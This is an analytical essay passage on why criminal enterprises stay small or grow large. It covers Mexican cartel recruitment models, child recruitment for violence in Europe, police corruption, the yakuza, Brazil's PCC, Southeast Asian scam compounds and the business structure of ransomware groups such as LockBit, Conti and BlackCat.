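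Prieto-Curiel and colleagues fitted the model to official figures for killings, missing people and imprisonments between 2012 and 2021. They assumed that 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the prisoners were cartel members. On these assumptions, membership rose from 115,000 in 2012 to about 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. Comparing this total with company workforces, they ranked the cartels as Mexico's fifth-largest employer, but the members are spread across 150 organisations, many of them at war with one another. The largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had about 31,000 members, and many had about 200.

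The paper is best known for its estimate that the cartels must recruit at least 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse, but its figures for 2021 suggest a lower threshold. The cartels recruited 19,300 people that year, or about 370 a week, and lost 6,500 to fighting and 5,700 to arrest. About 235 recruits a week would have replaced those losses, and the rest made the cartels larger. So 370 a week looks more like their actual intake than the minimum they need.

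Prieto-Curiel and colleagues then projected the effects of different policies to 2027.

| Policy | Weekly cartel deaths, compared with 2022 | Cartel members, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% more | 26% more |
| Arrests double | 8% more | 6% more |
| Recruitment halves | 25% fewer | 11% fewer |

Compared with no change in policy, doubling arrests prevents most of the projected growth in killings and members. Their summary of the middle row, that more arrests lead to more killings and more members, is true only in comparison with 2022.

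Halving recruitment does better in the model partly because it leaves the cartels with fewer killers, fewer targets and fewer people to bring in the next recruits. The model also assumes that the police can arrest only about 110 members a week, however many there are. A member's yearly risk of arrest therefore falls from about 5 percent when the cartels have 115,000 members to 3.3 percent when they have 175,000. In the earlier exposure calculation, by contrast, each new member added to the danger for the others. A fixed limit on arrests may be realistic where the police are overwhelmed, but it's less plausible for a group of fifty people in a country with a strong police force.

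With a single cartel, the equation reduces to ρ*C* − η − ω*C*², which can equal zero only if ρ² is at least 4ηω. The minimum recruitment rate therefore rises with the square root of arrests, so a cartel that recruits 10 percent faster than the minimum can survive a rise in arrests of up to 21 percent.

Soon after the paper appeared, the mathematician Raul Rojas argued in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023) that the shares of deaths and arrests, the starting total of 115,000 and its division among the cartels were all guesses. The researchers had tested their assumptions only within fairly narrow limits, such as 40,000 to 60,000 cartel deaths over the decade instead of 50,000. The true range is probably much wider than 160,000 to 185,000.

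Rojas's most damaging point is that the data can't separate the number of members from the rate of recruitment. Recruiting 1 percent of 100,000 members and 2 percent of 50,000 both bring in 1,000 people, and both could produce the same deaths and arrests. Rojas also asked why the government shouldn't reduce recruitment and arrest more people at the same time, which makes the title's "only way" hard to defend. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) later examined how to divide public money between the two approaches, through social and security spending.

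The estimate of annual recruits is more reliable than the estimate of total membership, since it depends less on how many members there are. Mexico had about 60 million people in work in 2023, so 19,300 recruits a year is roughly one for every 3,000 workers. Even if the true number were twice as high, the cartels would recruit only a small share of the country's workers each year. But Prieto-Curiel told AS/COA, an organisation that promotes ties between the countries of the Americas, that recruitment could be forced or financially driven. Cartels that have to force people to join may be short of workers at the wage they are willing to pay.

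### How recruits are found

Criminal groups have traditionally recruited relatives because references for other recruits are hard to get. Europol reports that some young people in criminal networks are members' children, whose parents expect them to take over one day. *The most threatening criminal networks and individuals*, from the EU's police training agency CEPOL, describes networks that combine kinship or diaspora ties with modern technology.

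Shared nationality may work in a similar way, though more weakly. In 37 percent of the networks on Europol's 2026 list, all the members have the same nationality. These networks have typically lasted longer and are more often hierarchical, but they operate on a smaller scale. This fits the idea that hiring from a familiar community makes staff more reliable but limits their number. But a network that works only in its home region might have members of one nationality simply because of where it is.

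Neighbourhoods supply most of the labour for street dealing, as in Chicago and Rio. The EU's drugs agency reports that gangs in Europe recruit young people from deprived neighbourhoods for intimidation, assaults and killings (DPA, *EU report finds drug cartels are increasingly recruiting young people*, 2026). The organisers supply the plan, weapons, money and transport.

Prisons bring together people who have already shown that they will break the law. In *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2009) studied more than 8,000 young offenders in Florida and found that a young burglar who served his sentence alongside other burglars was more likely to commit burglary again. For most crimes, the effect appeared only among those who had already committed that offence. Prison therefore seems to improve the skills or contacts of people who already commit a particular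 crime more than it draws in newcomers, although the study measured reoffending, not job offers.

Criminals can also recruit strangers online, which weakens the claim that they can't advertise. Europol describes fake job advertisements that attract call-centre workers and money mules, who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. Some EU countries have recruitment hubs for call-centre staff who speak the victims' languages. Fake advertisements are useful for filling jobs that sound lawful or take an hour to learn, but the employer still doesn't know whether he can trust the person who replies.

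Since 2025, Europol has been particularly concerned about criminals recruiting children. That April it set up a taskforce with eight countries, GRIMM, to tackle "violence-as-a-service", in which criminals pay others to threaten, assault or kill people. Albanian Daily News' *Eight Countries Launch Operational Taskforce to Tackle Violence-as-a-service* reported that organisers recruit young people online and instruct them remotely, partly to avoid detection and prosecution. Digital Watch's *Europol warns of rising online exploitation of minors* lists social media, games, e-commerce platforms and dark web portals among the places where they look for recruits. Some recruits have no criminal record, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*.

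Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News (2026) that this was "like a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". Children are cheap to hire partly because they face lighter penalties, or none if they are below the age of criminal responsibility. They may also understand the danger less well than adults. The organiser doesn't need their loyalty, since he may use a child only once and the child may know him only by a username.

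This approach has its own risks for the organiser. The child may not be able to identify whoever ordered the killing, but somebody nearby still has to hand over a gun. Hess reported for Euronews in April 2026 that the taskforce made 280 arrests in its first year. Those arrested included a Dutch man accused of driving the getaway car for two minors after a string of explosions in Germany. In a Swedish case, police arrested two 18-year-olds on suspicion of recruiting younger people for killings and helping to supply them with weapons and safehouses.

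The scale of child recruitment is hard to judge. The European Parliament (2026) stated that minors are involved in more than 70 percent of illegal market activities, and that criminals use children as young as 12 to deal drugs, carry cash and remove drugs from shipping containers. Europol's original wording, reprinted in Counter-IED Report's *Europol coordinates operation against terrorist content online targeting minors*, was that minors are involved in over 70 percent of criminal *markets*, and a market counts even if very few of its workers are children. Europol's 2026 report links only 6 percent of the most threatening networks, about four dozen, to the exploitation of young people, though it warns that a single network can involve many young people.

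### Specialists

According to Europol, minors rarely take part in high-level cybercrime networks, and the few who help with online fraud do simple tasks such as opening bank accounts. Networks can't fill skilled jobs by recruiting minors.

Good figures on specialists' pay are scarce. The marijuana pilot charged $60,000 for one small planeload and had to cover the cost of the flight out of that fee. A full-time worker on the American minimum wage of the early 1990s, $4.25 an hour, would have taken almost seven years to earn $60,000.

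A network can respond to this scarcity by sharing specialists with others. Europol found that almost 3 percent of the networks on its list specialise in laundering money for other criminals. One group that defrauded millionaires through fake cryptocurrency investments paid two other networks to launder the proceeds. Those networks recruited the money mules, so the fraudsters didn't have to find their own launderer or manage the mules. More than 90 percent of networks do some laundering themselves, so they seem to need specialists mainly for harder jobs, such as buying property or hiding cryptocurrency.

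Sharing specialists can also expose networks to police. Two mobile phones that police seized from a local drug dealer in Sweden led investigators to several networks across Europe, Asia and Australia, which were connected through the people and companies that served them all. Most investment fraud groups instead control the whole operation themselves. Europol thinks this is probably because the work requires specialised staff and dedicated equipment.

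### Which shortage limits size

A general shortage of workers doesn't seem to keep most criminal enterprises small. The Chicago gang hired foot soldiers at around the minimum wage despite the death rate, Mexico's cartels apparently recruited more people than they lost, and organisers in Europe can recruit teenagers through their phones. Labour can still be short locally, especially where a gang war makes the work more dangerous.

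A shortage of technical skill is a more plausible limit, but it affects what an enterprise can do more than how many people it can employ. A trafficker who can't find a pilot may have to buy from someone who has one. If he can hire a pilot for each flight, he can increase his sales without adding permanent staff.

The most serious shortage is probably of people competent and trustworthy enough to supervise others or handle money. If the Chicago gang had grown from fifty foot soldiers to five hundred and kept the same ratio of officers, it would have needed thirty officers instead of three. The leader could have found the extra foot soldiers in the neighbourhood, but each new officer would have handled his money or drugs and known enough to send him to prison.

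## How some criminal organisations grew very large

Some criminal organisations are hundreds of times the size of the Chicago gang. The yakuza, Japan's traditional crime syndicates, had 82,600 members in 2009, according to *Enforcement against Organized Crime Fosters Illegal Markets* (Hoshino and Kamada, 2020). Prosecutors in São Paulo put the membership of a gang that began in a Brazilian prison at about 40,000.

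The limits on illegal enterprises depend on circumstances that don't exist everywhere, such as police who will act on a tip. Seven conditions might let a criminal group grow.

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The state is too weak to make arrests | Informing on the boss does him little harm |
| Officials take part in the crime | They can also enforce deals and attack rivals |
| One corruptible police force has sole jurisdiction | A single bribe can buy safety and remove competitors |
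| The law tolerates membership | The group can have an office, a name and a known boss |
| The group sells protection instead of goods | A few feared people can serve a great many customers |
| The group is based in prisons | The state supplies recruits and keeps them within the gang's reach |
| The group works as a franchise | Separate gangs share a name, and nobody has to manage them all |

These conditions often occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A franchise may remove none of the limits, since the gangs inside it can be as small as independent ones.

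### One police force with sole jurisdiction

Early writers on American gambling assumed that police corruption led to monopoly. In his essay for the National Institute of Justice, Reuter worked out when this would be true. A police force that arrests every bookmaker except one gives that bookmaker a monopoly, and he can share the extra profit with the police. The arrangement is safe only if nobody else can arrest the bookmaker or investigate the police.

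Miami around 1950 fits this description. In 1967, Thomas Schelling analysed the Kefauver committee's evidence on the city and concluded that criminals had used the police to license bookmakers and collect money from them. Reuter thought that the criminals' control of the wire service was probably a cheap way to supervise the extortion. Schelling pointed out that a more enterprising police department could have used the gangsters as its collectors instead. Reuter doubted that the police could have done without criminals altogether, because they couldn't have run the wire service themselves.

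Corrupt police take a greater risk in protecting one bookmaker from competition when several agencies can enforce the same law. In 1950 only the city police were responsible for enforcing the gambling laws in New York. By 1970 the FBI could investigate operations that took interstate bets or more than $2,000 a day, the tax service could pursue unpaid betting taxes, and a state commission could investigate both gambling and the police's handling of it. While a corrupt force is driving out its chosen bookmaker's rivals, those rivals have a strong reason to talk to another agency. If the force succeeds, the one bookmaker left is an obvious target for honest investigators.

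Suppose the bookmaker and the police would together make $3 million a year more from a monopoly than from competition, but would lose $5 million if the arrangement were discovered. If each outside agency has an independent 25 percent chance of discovering it in a given year, the expected loss is $1.25 million with one agency, $2.9 million with three and $3.4 million with four. On these invented figures, a fourth agency makes the monopoly less profitable than competition, even if all the local police are corrupt.

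Reuter thought corruption could even make enterprises smaller. A corrupt officer's greatest fear is that another agency will arrest a bookmaker who then trades information about him. Honest agencies are most likely to catch the largest and most visible bookmakers, so the officer may arrest those himself and take bribes from the rest. Reuter allowed for exceptions, because police who want a high arrest rate may avoid large enterprises that take careful precautions.

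Secret recordings of New Jersey gangsters, including Angelo DeCarlo, gave Reuter the impression that they bribed police to avoid interruptions to their business and that the police would protect any operator who paid. That kind of corruption doesn't help one enterprise take over a market.

### Why easy entry might produce a boss

Sellers can also try to create a monopoly without help from the police. Leeson and Rogers argue in *Organizing Crime* (2012) that sellers have most reason to do this in trades that are easy to enter, because competition would otherwise destroy their profits. They can agree to divide up the market and keep newcomers out, but somebody has to punish members who cheat.

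Criminals can punish cheats with violence, which deters people more than a fine does. But a killing cannot be reversed if the victim turns out to be innocent. If every member of a cartel can kill suspected cheats, one mistake can start a war that destroys the whole group. Leeson and Rogers argue that members therefore give one boss the sole power to punish. But the boss can also use this power to rob them. In trades that are expensive to enter, criminals do better without a boss because they have less competition to suppress.

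The Sicilian Mafia and the Caribbean pirates of the early eighteenth century were organised differently. A man could start selling protection in Sicily with a gun, or sometimes just his fists, and his customers lived nearby. Each of the Mafia's hundred or more "families" had a boss who decided who could operate in his territory. Pirates needed an armed ship, at least five sailors and some knowledge of where merchant ships were going. At their peak there were about 2,400 pirates in crews that averaged 80, so only about thirty crews were competing. Crews elected their captains, could vote them out, and gave them special authority only in battle.

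From the 1970s the Sicilian Mafia moved into heroin, which was harder to enter than protection because it required laboratories, skilled chemists and foreign suppliers. As the theory predicts, the families' control weakened, and members could go into the heroin business with anyone they liked. But the state was also putting more pressure on the Mafia, and Leeson and Rogers accept that its leaders may have stopped holding full meetings partly to avoid attention.

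The New York gambling markets are a problem for this theory, because entry was easy but no boss controlled the trade and the bookmakers' cartel failed. Easy entry gives sellers a reason to form a cartel but does not help them enforce it. A protector probably finds it easier to keep rivals out, because they have to approach the same local shopkeepers, who can tell him.

The theory also explains the structure of a criminal group better than its size. Most Sicilian families had between 10 and 30 members. The largest, in Catania, had 214 at its height, and only 44 of them were initiated "men of honour". The pirate captain Bartholomew Roberts, who had much less power over his men than a Mafia boss, commanded more than 500. The Mafia as a whole was large because many small families used the same rules and sometimes sent representatives to a joint commission, which broke down whenever the important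 families went to war.

### The yakuza before and after toleration

Hoshino and Kamada explain that forming or joining a yakuza group is legal in Japan because the constitution protects freedom of association. Members therefore have much less need for secrecy. According to Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023), police preparing to enforce a new anti-yakuza law in the early 1990s collected members' business cards and photographs, and had members sign statements giving their rank and the names of their bosses and subordinates. Reuter's heroin wholesaler, by contrast, hid even his name from his workers.

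Members still go to prison for other crimes. Police arrested 7,335 members and associates in 2025, about four for every ten members and associates. But an arrested member can't incriminate his boss just by naming him, so the police need evidence that the boss ordered a particular crime.

The yakuza also sold services that depend on a well-known name. A bar with a violent customer could telephone the local gang, and businesses sometimes preferred yakuza to slow and expensive courts. A syndicate is a pyramid of gangs. Most members earn their own living and pay dues to the boss above them, so the boss at the top doesn't have to find work for thousands of people or supervise them.

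Yakuza membership in Japan peaked at about 184,100 in 1963, according to The Daily Beast's *Where Have Japan's Yakuza Gone?*. A 1992 law banned designated gangs from collecting protection money and restricted their use of offices during conflicts. Gendai ismedia reports that full membership fell from 63,800 in 1991 to 56,600 in 1992 and 43,100 in 2001. However, the total including associates was still about 83,600 at the end of 2000, according to The Japan Times' *Three groups dominate underworld* (2001). Many people had probably given up formal membership but kept working with the same gang.

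Local governments then passed ordinances that prohibited residents and companies from giving yakuza any benefit that might help their activities, including protection money, office space and insurance. These ordinances were in force throughout the country by October 2011. By the end of 2025 only 17,600 members and associates remained, including 9,400 full members, according to *As Japan’s Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*.

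Comparing prefectures that adopted the ordinances at different times suggests that the ordinances caused only about a fifth of this decline in the first few years. Members were also getting older. Large syndicates lost members about as quickly as small ones. The three biggest had 68 percent of all yakuza in 2000 and 69 percent in 2025.

Some of the crime moved into smaller groups. Hoshino and Kamada found that the ordinances increased the money that fraudsters took by telephone and email, and accounted for nearly 40 percent of the recent growth in organised fraud. Only 1 or 2 percent of former yakuza found lawful jobs between 2010 and 2013. The ordinances also led to more arrests of yakuza in Tokyo for fraud but not for other crimes, which makes it less likely that the police had simply become more active.

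Japanese police are increasingly concerned about *tokuryū*, anonymous groups that recruit through social media and job sites, commit frauds or robberies, and soon disband. Police arrested 6,679 people with suspected links to such groups in 2025, almost as many as they arrested from the yakuza. The yakuza's decline is good evidence that toleration matters, because many of the same criminals seem to have switched to smaller, shorter-lived groups once they lost that toleration.

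### A gang based in prisons

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Capital Command, shows that a criminal group can also grow where the police make many arrests. Inmates founded it in a São Paulo state prison in 1993, a year after police killed 111 prisoners at Carandiru, another prison in the state. State prosecutors estimated that it had about 11,000 members in 2013 and about 40,000 a decade later.

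Prisons help gangs recruit members and collect debts. The state brings in people with criminal experience, and a gang can watch them for years before admitting them. A dealer who is still free but expects to go to prison one day has a reason to pay his debts to the gang that runs the prison, even if nobody could find him in the city. More arrests may therefore strengthen the gang.

*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analyses hundreds of documents that the authorities seized from the PCC. The gang supplied drugs on credit, kept detailed accounts, recorded members' misconduct and used some of its profits to help members' families. Most of its punishments for unpaid debts and other offences were not violent, and Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that they worked partly because other criminals shunned offenders.

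The PCC therefore had credit, written accounts and a shared record of who could be trusted, all of which Reuter thought were very difficult for criminals to maintain. The accounts were still dangerous, since the authorities obtained them. But the gang's best-known leader, Marcos Willians Herbas Camacho, known as Marcola, has been in prison since 1999, so the gang had already learned to work with imprisoned leaders.

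The sociologist Gabriel Feltran has compared the PCC to the Freemasons, because members often run their own businesses while following shared rules and helping one another. Despite its 40,000 members, the PCC may therefore have fewer people working under direct orders than a much smaller company. The gang can still act together, as it did in May 2006, when it organised revolts in more than seventy prisons along with attacks on police in São Paulo.

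### Scam compounds and the Prince Group

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia have a workforce closer to that of an ordinary business. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office reported estimates that about 100,000 people in Cambodia and at least 120,000 in Myanmar might have been forced to work in online scams. They worked for many separate operators. Fake job advertisements attracted people who would never have knowingly applied for scam work, and guards stopped them from leaving or going to the police.

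A locked compound solves the problems of recruitment and informants, but neighbours and local officials will almost certainly notice it. It can therefore operate only if the local authorities tolerate it or own it.

In Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border, powerful families had their own armed forces. On 13 October 2026 Chinese courts sentenced three members of the Wei family's criminal group to death (Global Times, *Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death*, 2026). The courts found that since 2019 two groups had used the family's influence to set up compounds and its armed forces to protect the crime bosses who worked there. The courts linked 12.2 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) in gambling and fraud funds to the groups, which also took part in some of the frauds.

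Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and reports the courts' version of events. The death sentences are subject to review by China's Supreme People's Court, according to The Thaiger's *China hands death sentences to 3 Myanmar scam gang leaders*. The families had lost power before the sentencing. Rebels captured Laukkaing, the region's main town, in January 2024, and Myanmar handed several family leaders over to China. The families' armed forces had protected them from local police but could not protect them from a stronger army.

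The Prince Group in Cambodia was a much more conventional business, with interests in property and finance. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* announced that its founder, Chen Zhi, had been charged with fraud and money laundering, and that the department was seeking to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. That sum is a poor guide to what the scams earned, because the price of bitcoin had risen steeply since the group acquired the coins. The Prince Group has denied the allegations.

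Chen had advised two Cambodian prime ministers, and the American indictment accuses him of authorising bribes to foreign officials, according to Newsday. It is unclear how many compounds the group had. Some coverage of the indictment mentions at least ten, while *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) refers to hundreds.

The Chinese state media outlet Global Times also describes the Huione Group as a Prince Group subsidiary, in *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed after ringleader and key members*. If this is right, one conglomerate was involved in both the compounds and Huione Guarantee, the escrow market that served them.

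Whatever protection Chen had in Cambodia ended in January 2026, when the country sent him to China. China took custody of two of his associates in April and June. In July, Chinese authorities reportedly added a charge of intentional injury that could carry the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*).

Greig describes the group as dismantled, but some of its money remained. On 5 November 2026 the US Treasury imposed a third round of sanctions, on four people and 41 companies. It said employees had avoided the first two by moving funds to shell companies, relatives and assistants. Unlike a numbers bank, a lawful company can keep its property after its owner goes to prison.

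### Mexico and the removal of leaders

For much of the twentieth century one party, the PRI, governed Mexico and almost all its states, so traffickers protected by the right officials had little to fear from anyone else. In the 1980s officers of the federal security agency protected the Guadalajara cartel, which dominated the drug trade. The government abolished the agency in 1985 and arrested the cartel's leader, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, in 1989. The cartel then split into groups based in Tijuana, Juárez and Sinaloa.

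In *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?*, Trejo and Ley (2018) examined murders between cartels from 1990 to 2006, a period when opposition parties began to win state elections. They found that violence was strongly associated with a change of governing party in a state. They argue that new governors broke up the old networks of protection, so cartels built private armies to defend themselves and later used them to attack their rivals. These findings support Reuter's view that the number of independent authorities matters, and show that the end of a protected monopoly can be very violent.

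The cartels that came out of these wars can still be large, although estimates of their size conflict. In 2023 the US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that the Sinaloa cartel had more than 26,000 members, associates, facilitators and brokers, and that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel had about 18,800. The model of cartel recruitment put Jalisco much higher, at 31,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different people. The agency has described Jalisco as a franchise, and a local gang may have joined so that it could use the name to frighten rivals.

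From December 2006 the Mexican government concentrated on capturing or killing cartel leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared places where the government had removed a leader with similar places where it had not. Removing a leader increased killings linked to the cartels, mostly in the first six months, and homicides among the general population rose for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places on important transport routes.

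The government doesn't choose its targets at random, and may go after leaders where violence is already rising. Calderón and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching places with similar trends, though no match can be perfect. They suggest that removing a leader starts fights over who takes over and encourages rivals to attack. It may also leave local gunmen with no one to restrain them, which could explain why ordinary homicides stay high for longer.

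Removing leaders can also break up an organisation. After the army arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva in January 2008, his brothers blamed their allies in the Sinaloa cartel and went to war with them. Marines killed his brother Arturo in December 2009, and the Beltrán Leyva organisation then split into several smaller gangs. In Colombia, smaller groups also took over the cocaine trade in the 1990s after the police broke up the Medellín and Cali cartels.

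## Ransomware and the trade in cybercrime services

Online crime is much less tied to particular places than cartels and prison gangs are, because a program costs almost nothing to copy, the victim can be on another continent, and partners never have to meet. If illegal enterprises stay small mainly because they have to move goods and watch workers in person, online ones should have grown larger than the others.

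Ransomware is the best-documented test of whether criminal enterprises stay small. Attackers use it to encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key, and most now also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

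### How one attack is divided up

An attacker needs a way into a company's network, often a stolen password. Specialists called initial access brokers obtain this access and sell it. The average price of access to one victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, equal to less than 2 percent of that year's ransom payments, though many attackers get in without buying access.

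The attacker also needs the software. Under ransomware-as-a-service, a supplier writes and updates it, and independent attackers called affiliates use it for a share of the ransom. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment of online crime published in April, lists other services suppliers offer, including a site for publishing stolen files, help with negotiations and money laundering. The affiliate breaks in, copies the files and runs the encryption program.

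Somebody then has to bargain with the victim. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found that affiliates search the stolen files for insurance policies and bank statements to judge what the victim can afford. A supplier called DragonForce analyses the files for them and drafts letters and telephone scripts, for a fee that can exceed 20 percent of the ransom.

In one negotiation revealed by a leak from The Gentlemen, one of the busiest ransomware groups of 2026, the attackers asked for $250,000 and got $190,000 (Check Point Research, *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen*, 2026). The group advertises that affiliates keep 90 percent, which would be $171,000 of this ransom, leaving $19,000 for the operators. At LockBit, an older group whose operators take about 20 percent, the affiliates would have kept about $152,000 and the operators about $38,000. Several affiliates often work on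 one attack and divide their share.

Ransomware groups still have to launder their ransoms before they can spend them. Launderers serve all kinds of criminals, and Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That is about twenty times the year's ransom payments, so ransomware groups are probably minor customers of the launderers they use.

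### Why attackers buy instead of hiring

The internet, like Coase's telephone, could have favoured either large firms or outside suppliers, and in ransomware it seems to have favoured the suppliers. A supplier who has written a program for one affiliate can give it to a hundred others at little extra cost, so each affiliate would waste money by writing his own. Europol says that storing stolen files and running a site to publish them takes a lot of resources, which is another reason to share these services.

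Williamson's theory supports the same conclusion. A stolen password works with anybody's ransomware, so a broker and his customer don't depend on each other and have little reason to merge. Affiliates can switch ransomware suppliers just as easily. In LockBit's leaked chats, one victim was puzzled because a different group, RansomHub, had attacked it. The affiliate explained that he had changed suppliers and brought the victim's data with him.

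Commission also gives attackers a reason to work hard without supervision. A supplier can't watch an attacker whose real name he doesn't know, but the attacker keeps 80 or 90 percent of the ransom. If the police catch the attacker, he can give them the supplier's nickname and some messages, but perhaps not much more.

Some groups, such as Cl0p and Play, write their own software and carry out their own attacks. Europol describes them as closed groups whose members have probably worked together for years. They appear less often in records that the police seize from other criminals' suppliers. A closed group may have few members and still attack on a large scale. In early 2025 Cl0p claimed about 390 victims in one campaign, which exploited a flaw in a file-transfer product that all the victims used.

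### Partners who have never met

Criminals who buy from strangers need some reason to trust them. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus spent seven years interviewing police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals for *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). He argued that a nickname works like a brand. A newcomer can cheat someone and return the next day under another name, so other criminals prefer to deal with a name with years of honest trading behind it.

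Forums help by recording who has behaved well, vetting new members and judging disputes. An affiliate in the leaked LockBit chats identified himself by his username on one of them. But the police can seize these records. They closed the forum XSS and then, in 2026, RAMP and LeakBase, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*. Europol found that replacement forums usually open within weeks, often with some of the same people.

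Lusthaus also found that many cybercriminals work with people they know from school, university or the neighbourhood instead of trusting anonymous partners. Drug importers work with relatives in much the same way. If he is right, working online has loosened the old limit on recruitment less than it seems.

### Conti's payroll

Conti came closer than any other ransomware group to being an ordinary company. In February 2022 it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within days someone sympathetic to Ukraine published tens of thousands of its internal messages. The cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs used them for his series *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* (2022).

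Krebs found that Conti's salaried staff varied from 65 to more than 100. They worked in departments such as programming, testing and hacking, each with its own budget, and most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Check Point, which also analysed the messages in 2022, described performance reviews, fines, an employee of the month and a personnel department that recruited through Russian job sites. Some staff apparently didn't know they were working for criminals. Negotiators got between 0.5 and 1 percent of the ransom.

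Paying a hundred people $2,000 a month would cost $2.4 million a year. Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021, so ordinary wages were probably little more than 1 percent of its revenue. Managers and skilled hackers earned far more, but Conti could have paid for a much larger staff.

Keeping staff was harder. The work was repetitive, managers ignored requests for time off, and rival groups tried to hire the best people. Shortly before the leak, a manager told the staff that the boss had disappeared, there was no money for salaries, and they should take two or three months off. A lawful company whose chief executive disappeared would still have a board of directors to run it and a bank account to pay staff from.

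The leak is an extreme example of the danger each added member brings. The staff shared a chat system, so one person with access could expose everyone. By the earlier formula, a group of eighty people who each have a 2 percent chance of exposing it in a given year has a one in five chance of getting through that year. But the leak didn't lead to mass arrests, because most members seem to have been beyond the reach of Western police. Conti's political statement may have done more damage than the leak, since victims and their insurers feared that paying a group that had sided with Moscow would break sanctions.

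Conti shut down its brand in May 2022, but its members kept working. Europol reports that Qilin, Akira and Black Basta, three of the largest groups since then, all have ties to Conti. Black Basta's own chats were leaked in 2025.

### What the police did to LockBit's name

LockBit grew by recruiting affiliates instead of staff. When an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized its systems in February 2024, investigators found 194 affiliates. The agency later reported that 119 of them had negotiated with victims, and that up to 114 had paid to join but never received a ransom. Like the foot soldiers in the Chicago gang, most affiliates seem to have worked for a chance at a large payout that few of them received.

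The police also replaced the list of victims on LockBit's website with information about the group, and affiliates who logged in found a message showing that the police knew their usernames. In May the police named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. American prosecutors allege that he received at least $100 million as his share of the ransoms.

The seizure revealed that LockBit had kept stolen data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many lawyers and security advisers had told clients the group had too much to lose by breaking such promises. This reasoning is sound for decryption, since the victim finds out within hours whether the key works and can warn others. But nobody can check whether a criminal has deleted every copy of a file, so he loses nothing by keeping one unless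 somebody finds it.

LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80 percent, and the affiliates who stayed or joined were less impressive. Castaño and colleagues analysed records that a hacker took from LockBit's management system in 2025. Of the 75 accounts, 62 were labelled "newbie", and anyone could apply to join a junior programme for $777. At least seven affiliates from before the police operation had returned. The researchers could trace only about 6.8 bitcoin in ransoms, very roughly $600,000, though another 4.3 bitcoin reached the operators from unidentified sources.

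A well-known name is valuable to an illegal enterprise but hard to defend. Reuter thought the police could learn from a criminal's brand, and in LockBit's case they also damaged the brand by publishing what they had learned. The damage wasn't permanent. LockBit claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Some of those claims may be old or invented, and only about a fifth concerned American victims, compared with more than half before.

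### BlackCat and the unpaid affiliate

BlackCat, also called ALPHV, was another large supplier. In February 2024 one of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, and pharmacies and hospitals across the country couldn't get paid. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. A few days later the affiliate complained on RAMP that BlackCat's operators had kept all of it. The operators put up a fake notice saying that the police had seized their site, then disappeared.

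The earlier arithmetic about cheating explains why BlackCat's operators kept the affiliate's share. If he was due 90 percent, they gained $19.8 million by keeping it. American authorities estimated that BlackCat's attackers had collected nearly $300 million by September 2023, after about 22 months in business. At a commission of 10 to 20 percent, the operators would have needed seven to fifteen more months of normal trade to earn as much. The FBI had broken into their systems in December 2023, so they had good reason to doubt they would last that long.

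The affiliate couldn't sue, and a complaint on a forum would do little harm to people who were about to abandon their name. He said he still had the stolen data. In April RansomHub demanded a second payment from UnitedHealth, which suggests that he had taken the data to RansomHub. UnitedHealth was therefore harmed by a broken agreement between two criminals, and it had no way to make either of them keep a promise.

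Cheating is less of a problem when affiliates collect the ransom, because they have less to gain by stealing than the supplier does. RansomHub let affiliates collect the money and then send the supplier his 10 percent, and LockBit had advertised a similar arrangement. On a ransom of $190,000, a supplier who collects the money can steal the affiliate's $171,000, while an affiliate who collects it can steal only the supplier's $19,000 and would lose access to the software if he did.

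Smaller disputes can also break up a group. The founder of The Gentlemen was an affiliate of Qilin but left after a quarrel over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. Within months he was competing with his old supplier.

### Work that nobody can copy

Software is easy to copy, but somebody has to keep it running. Ben Collier, Richard Clayton and colleagues studied this work in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), mainly through people who ran "booter" services, websites where customers pay to knock other websites offline. Hosting companies kept shutting down the servers, payment accounts stopped working, and customers complained when attacks failed. One operator who had quit said he lost all motivation after almost a year.

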